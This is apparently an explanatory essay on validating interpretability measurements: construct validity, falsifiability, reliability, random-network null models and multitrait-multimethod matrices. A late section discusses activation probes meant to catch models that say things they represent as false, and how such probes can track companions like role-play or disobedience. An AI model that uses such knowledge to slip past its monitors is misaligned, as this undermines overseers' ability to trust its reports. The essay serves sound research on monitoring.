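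Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, define "world model", a term that researchers use in several senses, and add a condition that rules out trivial cases. In their definition, a network's internal state contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear one, can extract a simplified description of the world from it. They call the world model "learned" only if no function of the same kind can extract it from the input, because sometimes the input already contains it in that form. Statistics on which words occur together, for instance, contain a rough linear model of geography. For the falsehood claim, this condition means that a linear classifier given only the words of the statement should not be able to reproduce the probe's scores.

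### Three theories of construct validity

Theorists disagree about whether a construct's place in a web of relations is enough to define it, as the nomological account holds. In 2004, the psychologist Denny Borsboom proposed a causal account, under which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Messick and, later, Michael Kane developed an inferential account. They ask whether evidence and stated assumptions justify a particular interpretation and use of a score, which doesn't require proof that the attribute exists.

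Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues for the nomological account when researchers use benchmarks to measure capabilities such as reasoning. The causal account faces the objection that nobody knows what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning rather than behave as if it did. Work on internals has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as doing addition or representing the Golden Gate Bridge. The inferential account avoids this problem but gives researchers little help in working out what the construct is. Kane accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network, so the inferential and nomological accounts can work together.

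Borsboom objected that relations of this kind can unambiguously identify few, if any, of psychology's theoretical terms. Freiesleben replies that the problem may be that psychologists' networks of relations are too sparse. It is hard to get the same people to take dozens of tests, but easy to run the same model on dozens of benchmarks. This is a good reason to think correlations are easier to collect for models, but it doesn't show that more of them would ever single out one construct.

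The argument applies only in part to claims about internals. A mechanistic claim is usually causal already, and researchers can change activations directly, so a nomological network for such a claim should include interventions like the reasoning test in the table. Including them provides much of what Borsboom wanted, but doesn't settle whether the attribute has the right name. A probe's score depends causally on the activation, because the researcher computes the score from it, but we can't tell from this whether the relevant feature of the activation is "treated as false". For that we need the other relations in the network. Whether a model has attributes of this sort at all is a separate question.

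The relations may also leave several measures standing. In a lecture for economists, Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Construct Validity*, propose treating this as partial identification, meaning that the evidence narrows an answer to a range instead of a single value. The researcher lists candidate measures and writes each predicted relation as an inequality. For a candidate *m*, a related quantity *Z*, a distinct quantity *W* and two groups that ought to differ, these are

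corr(*m*, *Z*) ≥ *c*,

|corr(*m*, *W*)| ≤ *d*,

(mean of *m* in group 1 − mean of *m* in group 0) / (standard deviation of *m*) ≥ *δ*.

The researcher keeps every candidate that meets all the requirements. In an invented example, three probes are candidates for measuring falsehood. The researcher requires a probe's score to have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the model's rejections and no more than 0.2 with rare wording, and to differ by at least one standard deviation between wrong sums and right ones.

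| Probe | Correlation with rejections | Correlation with rare wording | Gap on sums | Share of the model's assertions that it represents as false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.4 | 4% |
| B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 19% |
| C | 0.61 | 0.19 | 1.1 | 11% |

Probe B scores best on two tests but fails the one for rare wording, which leaves A and C. The model therefore asserts what it represents as false between 4% and 11% of the time, before allowing for sampling error. Dell and Rambachan also recommend reporting by what margin each candidate meets each requirement. Here, the margins would show that C only just qualifies and that slightly stricter thresholds would leave only A. The range depends on which probes and requirements the researcher thought of, and a few well-measured relations are more useful than many doubtful ones.

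### A result that would refute the claim

Mechanistic Validity's falsifiability criterion requires researchers to state what result would refute their claim, with a metric, a threshold and a dataset chosen before they collect the evidence. The condition "if faithfulness is low" doesn't qualify, because it names no threshold or dataset. A test on the prompts used to find the circuit doesn't qualify either. As of May 2026, the framework's developers knew of no published circuit paper that had stated a quantitative condition in advance.

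The refusal claim could now become: "Adding 8*v* at layer 14 raises the model's refusal rate by at least 50 percentage points on 500 harmless requests from sources not used to find *v*." The researcher should also define refusal, for example as a response that declines the request and supplies none of what the user asked for, so that gibberish doesn't count. If the rate rises by only 30 points, the claim is false, although adding the vector clearly has an effect. The researcher can then make a weaker claim and test it on new requests.

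Without such a condition, researchers can explain away almost any result. They can call a circuit "distributed" if its faithfulness is low, or "general-purpose" if it affects other tasks. They can also set a threshold for one metric, then report a different metric when the result falls short.

The threshold needs a justification. Mechanistic Validity gives a sample condition under which a claim is refuted if interchange intervention accuracy falls below 0.10. But the random vectors that scored 0.44 on this metric would have passed easily. A useful threshold is one that rival explanations would probably fail to meet.

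A prediction may fail even when the claim is true. If ablating a head has no effect, the head may have no role in the task, but the ablation method may also be unsuitable, or the prompts may not engage the mechanism. A test never bears on one hypothesis alone, which philosophers call the Duhem–Quine problem. Researchers can address it by listing these other explanations beforehand and planning a check for each. In the refusal experiment, the researcher could require the unmodified model to comply with at least 95% of the harmless requests, since if it already refused most of them, refusals could not increase much.

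### The unit as a hypothesis

The phrase "the refusal direction" also contains a guess about the unit, that refusal corresponds to a single direction rather than a neuron or a subspace. Joshi and colleagues note that probes trained on different datasets can find different directions within the same subspace, each capturing part of the concept. If directions at right angles to *v* also cause refusal, the word "the" is wrong and the subspace is the better unit.

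Researchers largely gave up on single neurons because many of them respond to inputs that seem unrelated. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Superposition was a major reason for training sparse autoencoders. Several papers in 2026 reconsidered single neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders.

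Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay offered as a working hypothesis. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but the blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the 90% and 1.7% figures measure different things.

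Whether a neuron has a single meaning depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who knows this history can see one function that later extended to new inputs, while someone who sees only the inputs might count two. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage changes with the definition of "one thing" and the treatment of weak activations.

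*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) defines a neuron by what it adds to the model's output as well as by what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to a question about a password-cracking program and to one about the author of a Gospel. Its output connects the two questions, because it adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. That figure does not count neurons that add unrelated concepts at different times.

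A better approach is to say how neurons could fail as units and then test for it. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, does this for three possible failures: neurons might have no identifiable roles of their own, might respond strongly to inputs too varied for a short description, or might not allow descriptions precise enough to predict their activity. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, and most neurons had one role or one that clearly dominated. A judge model given a written description of a neuron could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it. But the comparison passages were random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a closely related subject. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several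 meanings.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods but usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers. So the best unit may depend on the task. To study refusal, a researcher could test a neuron, a direction and a subspace on the same new requests and keep the smallest unit that does what the claim requires.

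### Two names that don't pick out a mechanism

In 2023 Heimersheim and Janiak described a circuit in a small four-layer transformer that completes docstrings, the notes that document a Python function. If a function takes the arguments "path", "size" and "mode", and the docstring has already covered "path" and "size", the model predicts "mode". A researcher might call this variable binding, meaning that the model tracks which name goes with which role. But the circuit's attention heads could also produce this result by finding "size" in the function's definition and copying the name that follows it. As long as docstrings list the arguments in their original order, both accounts predict "mode", and the word "binding" adds nothing to "positional copying". To justify the word, the researcher has to find prompts for which the two accounts make different predictions. If the docstring gives each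 description before the name and shuffles the order, binding predicts the name that fits the description, whereas positional copying predicts the next name in the function's definition.

The term "bias circuit" is harder to define. Suppose a model tends to continue "The nurse said that" with "she", and a researcher finds heads whose ablation weakens this tendency. The same heads may also produce "she" after "The queen said that", where the pronoun follows from the meaning of the noun. If ablation weakens both equally, the experiment supports the claim that these heads carry information about gender. Calling them a bias circuit requires a definition of bias that excludes the queen example, such as a preference for one pronoun when the noun leaves gender open. Under that definition, we should expect some intervention to change the continuation for "nurse" without changing the one for "queen".

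There may be no such intervention on these heads. The model might store a strong association with women for "queen" and a weaker one for "nurse", and use the same heads to turn both into pronouns. Removing the heads to reduce bias would then also make the model worse at ordinary English. The definition above also leaves open the standard of comparison. If a model gives "she" a probability of 0.9 for a nurse in a country where nine in ten nurses are women, it is biased relative to an even split but not relative to the workforce.

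## Check the instrument before reading it

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on one layer of a chat model, and the probe is 87% accurate at distinguishing requests the model refused from requests it answered. Its accuracy might fall to 75% on a new sample of prompts. The same kind of probe might also reach 87% on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about refusal. The researcher should rule out both possibilities before using the 87% figure as evidence about the model.

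### Error in a network that repeats itself exactly

Classical test theory, the mathematics behind psychological testing, treats an observed score *X* as the sum of a true value *T* and an error *E*:

*X* = *T* + *E*.

If the errors are unrelated to the true values, the reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variance that comes from true differences:

*ρ* = σ<sub>T</sub>² / (σ<sub>T</sub>² + σ<sub>E</sub>²).

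For example, a researcher might score each of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads by how much ablating it harms performance. If the standard deviation is 0.06 for the true effects and 0.04 for the errors, the reliability (true variance divided by total variance) is 0.0036 / (0.0036 + 0.0016), or about 0.69. Mechanistic Validity requires at least 0.7 and describes anything lower as more noise than signal. By its own formula, noise exceeds signal only when reliability is below 0.5, so the 0.7 threshold is a stricter convention.

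The ratio makes sense only for a set of things that differ, such as heads, neurons or layers. A single circuit has one true faithfulness value, with no variance, so a researcher should report a confidence interval for that value instead.

Unlike a person, who may be tired or remember the questions when taking a test a second time, a network with the same weights and prompt does the same arithmetic every time, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Two runs of an identical analysis will therefore agree almost perfectly, so their agreement can't be used to estimate the error. The error comes from choices that could have been different. The researcher picked a few hundred prompts from the many that would have worked, and wrote them in a particular style. Training a probe or a sparse autoencoder may involve random starting weights and a random order of examples, so a second training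 run can produce a different direction. If the score depends on text the model generates, the random choice of words also adds error.

Training the same architecture from a new seed would also give a different network. That variation counts as error if the claim is about how models of this design handle refusal, but not if the claim is about one released model.

In 1972 Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory, which splits *E* into its sources. Mechanistic Validity recommends it because the remedy depends on the source. More prompts reduce the error from sampling prompts, but they don't help if a sparse autoencoder learns different features on each run. When prompts are the problem, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the benefit of collecting *n* times as many:

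*ρ*<sub>n</sub> = *nρ* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

Going from 50 prompts to 100 would raise a reliability of 0.6 to 0.75 (1.2 / 1.6), as long as the new prompts are of the same kind as the old ones.

Researchers usually estimate the uncertainty in a single score with the bootstrap. They draw prompts at random from the evaluation set, with repeats allowed, recompute the score, and do this hundreds of times to see how much it varies. In Mechanistic Validity's hypothetical example, the circuit for indirect object identification has a faithfulness of 0.87 with a standard deviation of 0.06 over samples of 100 prompts, so the 95% interval is roughly 0.75 to 0.99. Four times as many prompts would halve the standard deviation. But if all the prompts follow one template, the interval doesn't show that the score might drop to 0.61 on a paraphrase. The researcher also needs to set evaluation prompts aside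 before searching for the circuit, since a circuit chosen for doing well on certain prompts will get an inflated score on them.

### Units, misses and comparisons between models

The published 87% for that circuit is a ratio of two logit differences. A logit is the raw score a model gives a word before converting the scores to probabilities. The right name's logit exceeds the wrong name's by an average of 3.56 in the full model and 3.10 in the circuit alone. Another circuit in GPT-2 Small, which completes ranges of years with a later year, keeps about 89% of the full model's performance, measured as a difference in probabilities. Because the measures differ, we can't conclude from these percentages that the second circuit is more complete. A faithfulness score also depends on the prompts and the ablation method, so its meaning is clear only when both are reported along with the measure.

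Sensitivity matters most when researchers use an instrument to find components. A method that assigned every head to the circuit would never miss one, so its hit rate is meaningless without its rate of false alarms. Signal detection theory combines the two as

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose a circuit has 12 of the 144 heads, and a method flags 10 of them along with 13 of the other 132. The hit rate is 0.83, the false alarm rate is 0.10, and *d′* is about 2.3, which Mechanistic Validity counts as strong. Yet only 10 of the 23 flagged heads belong to the circuit. When real members are rare, a researcher should report this proportion as well. Both figures require a network in which the true circuit is known. If an earlier study found the "true" circuit with a similar method, some agreement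 is automatic.

Measurement invariance means that the same score indicates the same thing in different groups. Psychologists test it when they compare countries or age groups, and for networks the groups are models. If a score equals *a* + *b* × (true strength of the mechanism), there are three levels to test in order: the construct exists in both models, the slope *b* is equal, and the starting point *a* is equal. *Mechanistic Validity* suggests an easier substitute, subtracting each model's own untrained baseline. In its made-up example, GPT-2 Small scores 0.78 with a baseline of 0.44, and Pythia-160M scores 0.31 with a baseline of 0.29. The gaps are 0.34 and 0.02 (the website mistakenly gives the first as 0.04). Subtracting the baseline removes a difference in *a* but not in *b*, so it shows that Pythia's score is barely above its baseline, but not that the mechanism in GPT-2 Small is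 17 times as strong.

Invariance can fail within a single model. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models how confident they were in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels, and a choice between answering and passing when a wrong answer loses two points. Before running the study, they set 0.60 as the minimum acceptable correlation between formats. The correlations were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, a failure that a researcher using only one format would have missed. One reason is that 13,121 of the 15,000 numerical replies were 90 or higher, which left little variation to correlate with the other formats. But the two formats without numbers also agreed poorly, and the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had given a confidence of at least 90.

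### Networks with nothing to find

A baseline is the score an instrument gives when the thing it is supposed to detect is absent. Interpretability researchers have used two versions. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues studied saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. When they randomised the classifier's weights, some maps still looked plausible. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks for probes. They gave each word an arbitrary label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the probe to predict it. Since the labels have no meaning, the probe can succeed only by memorising. They subtracted the probe's accuracy on this task from its accuracy on the real one and called the difference selectivity. A probe with 90% accuracy on grammar and 85% on the control would have a selectivity of 5 points.

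*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns such checks into a general statistical test. Its title refers to a 2009 study by Bennett and colleagues, who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. The standard analysis found locations in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotional content, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

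The paper repeats the demonstration with BERT, an early language model, after replacing all its weights with random ones. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and averaged the activations over the words of each sentence. At each layer they computed the principal components, the directions along which the averages varied most, and correlated each component with the labels. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level, though the network had not been trained. They also trained a probe on each layer, and it predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance.

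These two results have different causes. The correlations arose by luck from running many tests without correction, and a standard correction should remove them. The probe probably succeeds because it has found real information. Even a random network gives each word its own vector, so the average activation depends on which words the sentence contains, and words like "awful" indicate its sentiment. That information was in the text before the network processed it, so the probe's success doesn't show that the network computes sentiment.

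*Dead Salmons* judges an explanation by how well it answers questions about the network, such as how the output would change if someone set an activation to zero, and distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail. The first is estimation error, which arises because the researcher has only a finite sample or has tried many analyses. Chance correlations are an example. The second is misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted kind answers the questions badly. This could happen when a researcher looks for a straight direction but the network stores the information along a curve. The third is non-identifiability, where incompatible explanations answer all the questions equally well. The fourth is a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim, as when a researcher reports a probe's accuracy as evidence that the network computes sentiment. Ordinary statistics can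 deal with estimation error, and null models can deal with much of the mismatch, but neither resolves non-identifiability.

The paper proposes a graded series of null models. A researcher can work out what each one tests from what it leaves intact:

| Null model | What it leaves intact | What a clearly higher score on the real network supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | The score isn't just the probe's capacity to fit arbitrary labels |
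| All weights random | The architecture and the input text | Training contributed to the result |
| Random layers with trained word vectors | What training stored about each word by itself | The layers add something to the word vectors |
| One block of layers reset to random weights | Everything learned elsewhere in the network | That block's learned weights matter |
| Random rotation of the activations at one layer | All distances and angles between activations | The result depends on particular neurons, or on how later layers read the activations |
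| Partly trained checkpoint | Whatever the network learned early | The mechanism developed later in training |

The null has to suit the instrument. Rotating the activations leaves an ordinary linear probe's accuracy unchanged, because the probe can learn rotated weights. Rotation is therefore useless as a null for a claim about decodability, though it can test a claim about individual neurons.

To run the test, the researcher applies the whole method to *B* null networks and counts the number *k* that score at least as high as the real one. The *p*-value is

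*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

If 2 of 100 random networks match the real score, *p* is 3/101, or about 0.03. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, just under 0.05, so the test need not take much compute.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three such tests, with 100 random networks in each. For sentiment, linear probes on every layer of trained BERT clearly beat guessing on 1,000 sentences, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better. The third test used Pythia-160M and tested whether a probe could predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name. The random networks in this test kept the trained word vectors and had random layers after them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the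 end of the network, whereas the trained layers improved it slightly, ending about 25 standard deviations above the random networks. Training therefore improved the predictions, but by much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

A mechanism can be present even when a result does no better than the null. BERT may well compute something about sentiment that a linear probe on averaged activations can't separate from the effect of single words. A better test would use sentences whose individual words suggest the wrong sentiment, such as "not at all awful".

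The same problem arises with trained networks when the text contains the answer. Ghosh and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether a model's ten answers to the same question would disagree. On factual questions, the probes usually worked by the second layer. But a simple classifier that saw only the words of the question did better than the probe at that point in 9 of 11 combinations of model and question set, so the probes' early success is not evidence that the model detects early whether it can recall a fact. Over all 24 combinations, including mathematics problems, the classifier did better in 12 and tied in one. At their best layers, the probes did better than the classifier in every combination, so the later activations probably do contain more than the wording.

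### Explanations of random transformers

Sparse autoencoders need a similar check, because researchers often judge them by how well a language model can describe their features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared each trained model with three random versions. The first had the weights from before training. For the second, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and for the third they did the same but kept the trained word vectors. They also ran a control on the trained model in which a word received a new random vector each time it appeared, so that there was no consistent structure to find.

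For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a description based on the text that activated the feature. It then tried to distinguish passages with the activating words marked from passages with the wrong words marked. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The smallest random models scored lower, so the test detected some difference at that size.

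The descriptions of features in random networks weren't wrong. Such a feature typically responds to one word, and a language model can easily describe that. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy. If a share *p*<sub>i</sub> of a feature's activation falls on word *i*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log *p*<sub>i</sub>,

which is 0 for a feature that responds to a single word and rises as its activation spreads over more words. In the trained models, the average entropy increased from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers contain more abstract features. In the random models it stayed low. Entropy is only a rough guide to abstractness, since the meaningless control had the highest entropy of all.

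Heap and colleagues criticize the average description score, but they accept that sparse autoencoders may capture much more from trained networks than from random ones. Their result may also depend on language, where single words already carry meaning. Other researchers found that sparse autoencoders recovered considerably more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess than from random ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites Heap and colleagues' paper under its earlier and broader title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

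Causal methods can fail in the same way if the instrument is flexible enough. To test whether a network carries out an algorithm, a researcher looks for one of the algorithm's variables in the activations. For indirect object identification, the variable might record whether the sentence has the order "Mary and John … Mary gave" or "Mary and John … John gave". An alignment map *φ* rewrites an activation in new coordinates, some of which stand for the variable. The researcher replaces those coordinates with their values from another sentence, converts the result back with the inverse of *φ*, and runs the rest of the network. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

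Researchers usually restrict *φ* to linear maps such as rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without a restriction, for any algorithm that solves the network's task, some map aligns the network with it perfectly. The proof assumes that no two inputs produce the same activation at a layer, that for every possible output each layer has an activation that leads to it, and that the algorithm's steps can fit the order of the layers. Roughly, each activation identifies its input, so the map can work like a lookup table. It identifies the inputs from their activations, computes the algorithm's answer and supplies an activation that makes the network give that answer.

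The theorem only establishes that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one. In their smaller task, the network had to decide whether the first two of four short vectors match if and only if the last two do. On a random three-layer network, a flexible map reached more than 80% accuracy. For indirect object identification, flexible maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with random Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models can't do the task even after training. In the largest model, linear maps came close to perfect alignment only when training was complete.

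This flexibility had limits. One algorithm for the vector task stayed near 50% with every kind of map, and the flexible map failed when the training and test sentences used different names. So a researcher who uses such a map should test it on new names as well as new sentences, and report the accuracy for simpler maps and for an untrained network.

Mechanistic Validity attributes its comparison of an accuracy of 0.48 with 0.44 for random vectors to Sutter and colleagues, but neither figure is in the main text of their paper. The 0.48 comes from the Mechanistic Validity project's own work on subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, a model and task that don't feature in Sutter and colleagues' main experiments. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion M3* gives 0.44 as a hypothetical baseline, lists the expected value as about 0.25 to 0.35, and marks the real one as still to be computed. Another page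 of the website uses 0.38 in the same example. The comparison is therefore hypothetical, not a finding to cite. A score must beat the higher of the random-vector and untrained-network baselines by 0.10, so 0.48 would narrowly pass if that baseline were 0.38 and fail if it were 0.44.

### A worked example: which neurons respond to a loop

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) builds an instrument that includes most of these checks. The instrument measures how strongly each neuron in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming, responds to a given element of Python, such as the `for` loop, which repeats a step for each item in a list.

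The instrument uses three sets of generated prompts. Set A contains real loops. Set B contains the word "for" in other roles, such as in a comment, quoted text or part of a name. Set C is ordinary code with no particular target. The generator draws everything around the target, including names, length and nearby statements, at the rates found in 253,398 public Python files, and records each draw. Averaging over set A removes the peculiarities of single prompts, and subtracting set B removes the response to the word itself.

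Set C supplies the unit. For each neuron and each kind of position in the code, Wilam computes the mean activation *μ*₀ and the standard deviation *σ*₀ on ordinary code, then converts every activation *x* to

*z* = (*x* − *μ*₀) / *σ*₀.

The neuron's reading is the mean of *z* over set A minus the mean over set B.

Suppose an invented neuron has *μ*₀ = 0.40 and *σ*₀ = 0.25. Three prompts from set A give activations of 0.90, 1.00 and 1.10, with a mean of 1.00, and three from set B give 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, with a mean of 0.50. The standardised means are (1.00 − 0.40) / 0.25 = 2.4 and (0.50 − 0.40) / 0.25 = 0.4. The reading is the difference, 2.0, so the neuron's mean activation is two of its ordinary standard deviations higher for the loop than for the word alone. A second neuron with the same activations but a *σ*₀ of 10 would have a reading of only 0.05.

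Wilam then generates a second battery of prompts from the same list, with new names and surroundings. If the means are now 0.98 for set A and 0.53 for set B, the first neuron's reading is 0.45 / 0.25 = 1.8. To express such differences for the whole network, Wilam treats the readings of all 147,456 neurons as one long vector, the profile, and computes the distance between the two batteries' profiles:

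*d* = √(2(1 − cos)),

where cos is 1 if the profiles point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. This distance is the noise unit. With a cosine of 0.986, the median in the study, *d* is about 0.17. If the profiles from two stages of training had a cosine of 0.90, they would be 0.45 apart, or 2.7 noise units, which is more than a new draw of prompts would typically produce.

Nine checks determine how the instrument may be used on this model. Some covered all 188 Python elements in the study, and others covered a subset.

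| Check | Question | Result on OpenCoder-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Do the two batteries give the same profile? | Median cosine of 0.986 |
| Convergence | How many prompts are enough? | A median of 56 out of 720 |
| Length | Do longer prompts change the profile? | Median of 2.4% of neurons affected, but 49% for `for` and 55% for `with` |
| Re-weighting | Does a different mix of surroundings change it? | Yes, by a median of about 2.3 noise units |
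| Calibration | Do the intervals have the right width? | Yes at the median, but too narrow for 33 elements |
| Companions | Do sets A and B contain the same nearby statements? | No, for all eight elements tested |
| Shuffled labels | Does a profile remain after mixing sets A and B? | The real profile is at least 7.2 times the null's 95th percentile |
| Split halves | Do two halves of one set differ as much as A and B? | The real profile is at least 6.0 times the null's 95th percentile |
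| Floor on *σ*₀ | Does the minimum value allowed for *σ*₀ matter? | Hardly, at most 0.035 noise units |

Only the shuffled-label and split-half checks can disqualify the instrument. The other seven checks limit what a researcher may conclude. For example, the re-weighting result means that profiles are comparable only when the prompts have the same mix of surroundings. This arrangement is sensible, but it lets the instrument pass when part of its design has failed. Wilam's target was for the share of prompts with a given companion statement to differ by at most 0.15 between sets A and B, but the largest differences ranged from 0.19 to 0.68. Correcting the mix moved the `for` profile by about 3 noise units and the `with` profile by 5.5, so both profiles partly reflect the code that usually surrounds these statements.

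Two untrained versions of the model provide a further baseline. On these, the two batteries agreed with a cosine of about 0.71, compared with at least 0.98 at every trained checkpoint. Even a network that had learned nothing gave fairly repeatable readings, because the prompts and the architecture were the same each time. Response size separated the networks more clearly. It was about 6 for the untrained versions and 49 to 69 for the trained ones.

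The noise unit leaves out the variation that other forms of each element would add, because both batteries use the same eight basic forms and change only the details around them. Wilam found the unit too small for confidence intervals and computes these by resampling the forms. The choice of *σ*₀ also affects which neurons stand out. Wilam lists the 5% of neurons with the highest readings, and coarser divisions of the code into kinds of position gave lists that shared a median of 73% to 87% of their neurons with the original.

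An ordinary linear probe would have been much simpler, but too many of its scores were near 100% to rank the elements or track them through training. Its median accuracy at distinguishing set A from set B was 99.8% at the first trained checkpoint and 99.9% at the last.

Wilam has used the instrument on only one model and one programming language, and lists replication on a second model as still to be done, so nobody has tested its invariance across models. Its hit rate is also unknown, because there is no independent list of the neurons that respond to loops. A researcher could estimate the hit rate by building a small network with a known mechanism and checking whether the profile finds it.

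## Check that the measure tracks the named property and not a companion

Wilam's instrument gave nearly identical readings from two sets of prompts, yet its profile for the `for` loop partly reflected the code that usually surrounds one. Repeating the measurement can't reveal this kind of error, because each new set of prompts includes the same kind of surrounding code. A comparison with null models won't reveal it either if the network also learned about the surrounding code during training.

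This problem is severe for lie detectors. Researchers train probes to detect from a model's activations whether it has just said something false, hoping that developers can use them to catch models that mislead people. In the training data, the false statements are often also ones that a prompt asked for, that the model would otherwise be unlikely to make, or that suit a character it is playing. A probe that detects one of these companion properties instead of falsehood will look accurate as long as the two occur together.

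### Two properties, two methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, asked psychologists for two kinds of evidence. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with a different method of measuring the same property. It has discriminant validity if it doesn't agree too closely with measures of other properties. To check both at once, a researcher measures at least two properties by at least two methods and tabulates all the correlations in a matrix. Trochim, in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, describes the matrix as partly an attempt to give researchers a practical procedure, which the nomological network lacked.

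Suppose a researcher collects 400 answers from a chat model and uses two methods to measure whether the model treats each answer as false and whether the answer disobeys an instruction. The first method applies a linear probe for each property to the model's activations. For the second, the researcher shows the model each exchange afterwards, asks about each property separately, and records how much more probable "yes" is than "no". The results below are invented, with reliabilities in brackets.

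| | Falsehood, probe | Disobedience, probe | Falsehood, question | Disobedience, question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood, probe | (0.92) | | | |
| Disobedience, probe | 0.65 | (0.90) | | |
| Falsehood, question | 0.55 | 0.25 | (0.85) | |
| Disobedience, question | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.30 | (0.83) |

*F* stands for falsehood, *D* for disobedience, *p* for the probe and *q* for the question. Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. The first is that two measures of the same property should have a correlation well above zero. Here the probe and the question correlate at 0.55 for falsehood and 0.60 for disobedience, which is reasonable convergent evidence.

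Second, each of those correlations should be higher than the correlations between different properties measured by different methods:

*r*(*F*<sub>p</sub>, *F*<sub>q</sub>) > *r*(*F*<sub>p</sub>, *D*<sub>q</sub>) and *r*(*F*<sub>p</sub>, *F*<sub>q</sub>) > *r*(*D*<sub>p</sub>, *F*<sub>q</sub>).

The 0.55 for falsehood exceeds both 0.45 and 0.25, and so does the 0.60 for disobedience.

Third, it should also be higher than the correlations between different properties measured by the same method:

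*r*(*F*<sub>p</sub>, *F*<sub>q</sub>) > *r*(*F*<sub>p</sub>, *D*<sub>p</sub>) and *r*(*F*<sub>p</sub>, *F*<sub>q</sub>) > *r*(*F*<sub>q</sub>, *D*<sub>q</sub>).

The 0.55 exceeds 0.30, but the falsehood probe still fails because it agrees more closely with the disobedience probe (0.65) than with the other measure of falsehood (0.55). The disobedience probe fails for the same reason.

The fourth requirement is that the properties relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method the researcher uses. Testing this requires at least three properties. For example, if the probes for falsehood and disobedience correlate more strongly than the probes for falsehood and rare wording, the same should hold for the questions.

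Falsehood and disobedience may go together in these 400 answers, which would raise all the correlations between measures of them. But the correlation is only 0.30 when measured with the questions. The questions are less reliable than the probes, and unreliability weakens correlations. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities corrects for this, and gives 0.71 for the probes and 0.36 for the questions. Much of the agreement between the probes therefore seems to come from something they share, such as the prompts used to train them.

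The convergent evidence is also weaker than it looks, since both methods depend on the same model. If playing a character changes how the model answers questions about its own honesty, it may similarly change the activations that the probe reads. Intervening on the activations would be a more independent second method.

In its case study of probing, Mechanistic Validity draws a matrix of this kind for ordinary practice and leaves every comparison blank, because researchers usually train one probe for one concept. The researcher's purpose determines what belongs in the matrix. In a recent restatement of the method, Marsh et al. quote Campbell and Fiske's remark that one tester's unwanted response set may be the trait another tester wants to measure. For example, a researcher building a lie detector needs to rule out disobedience, which is the main interest of a researcher studying how models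 follow instructions.

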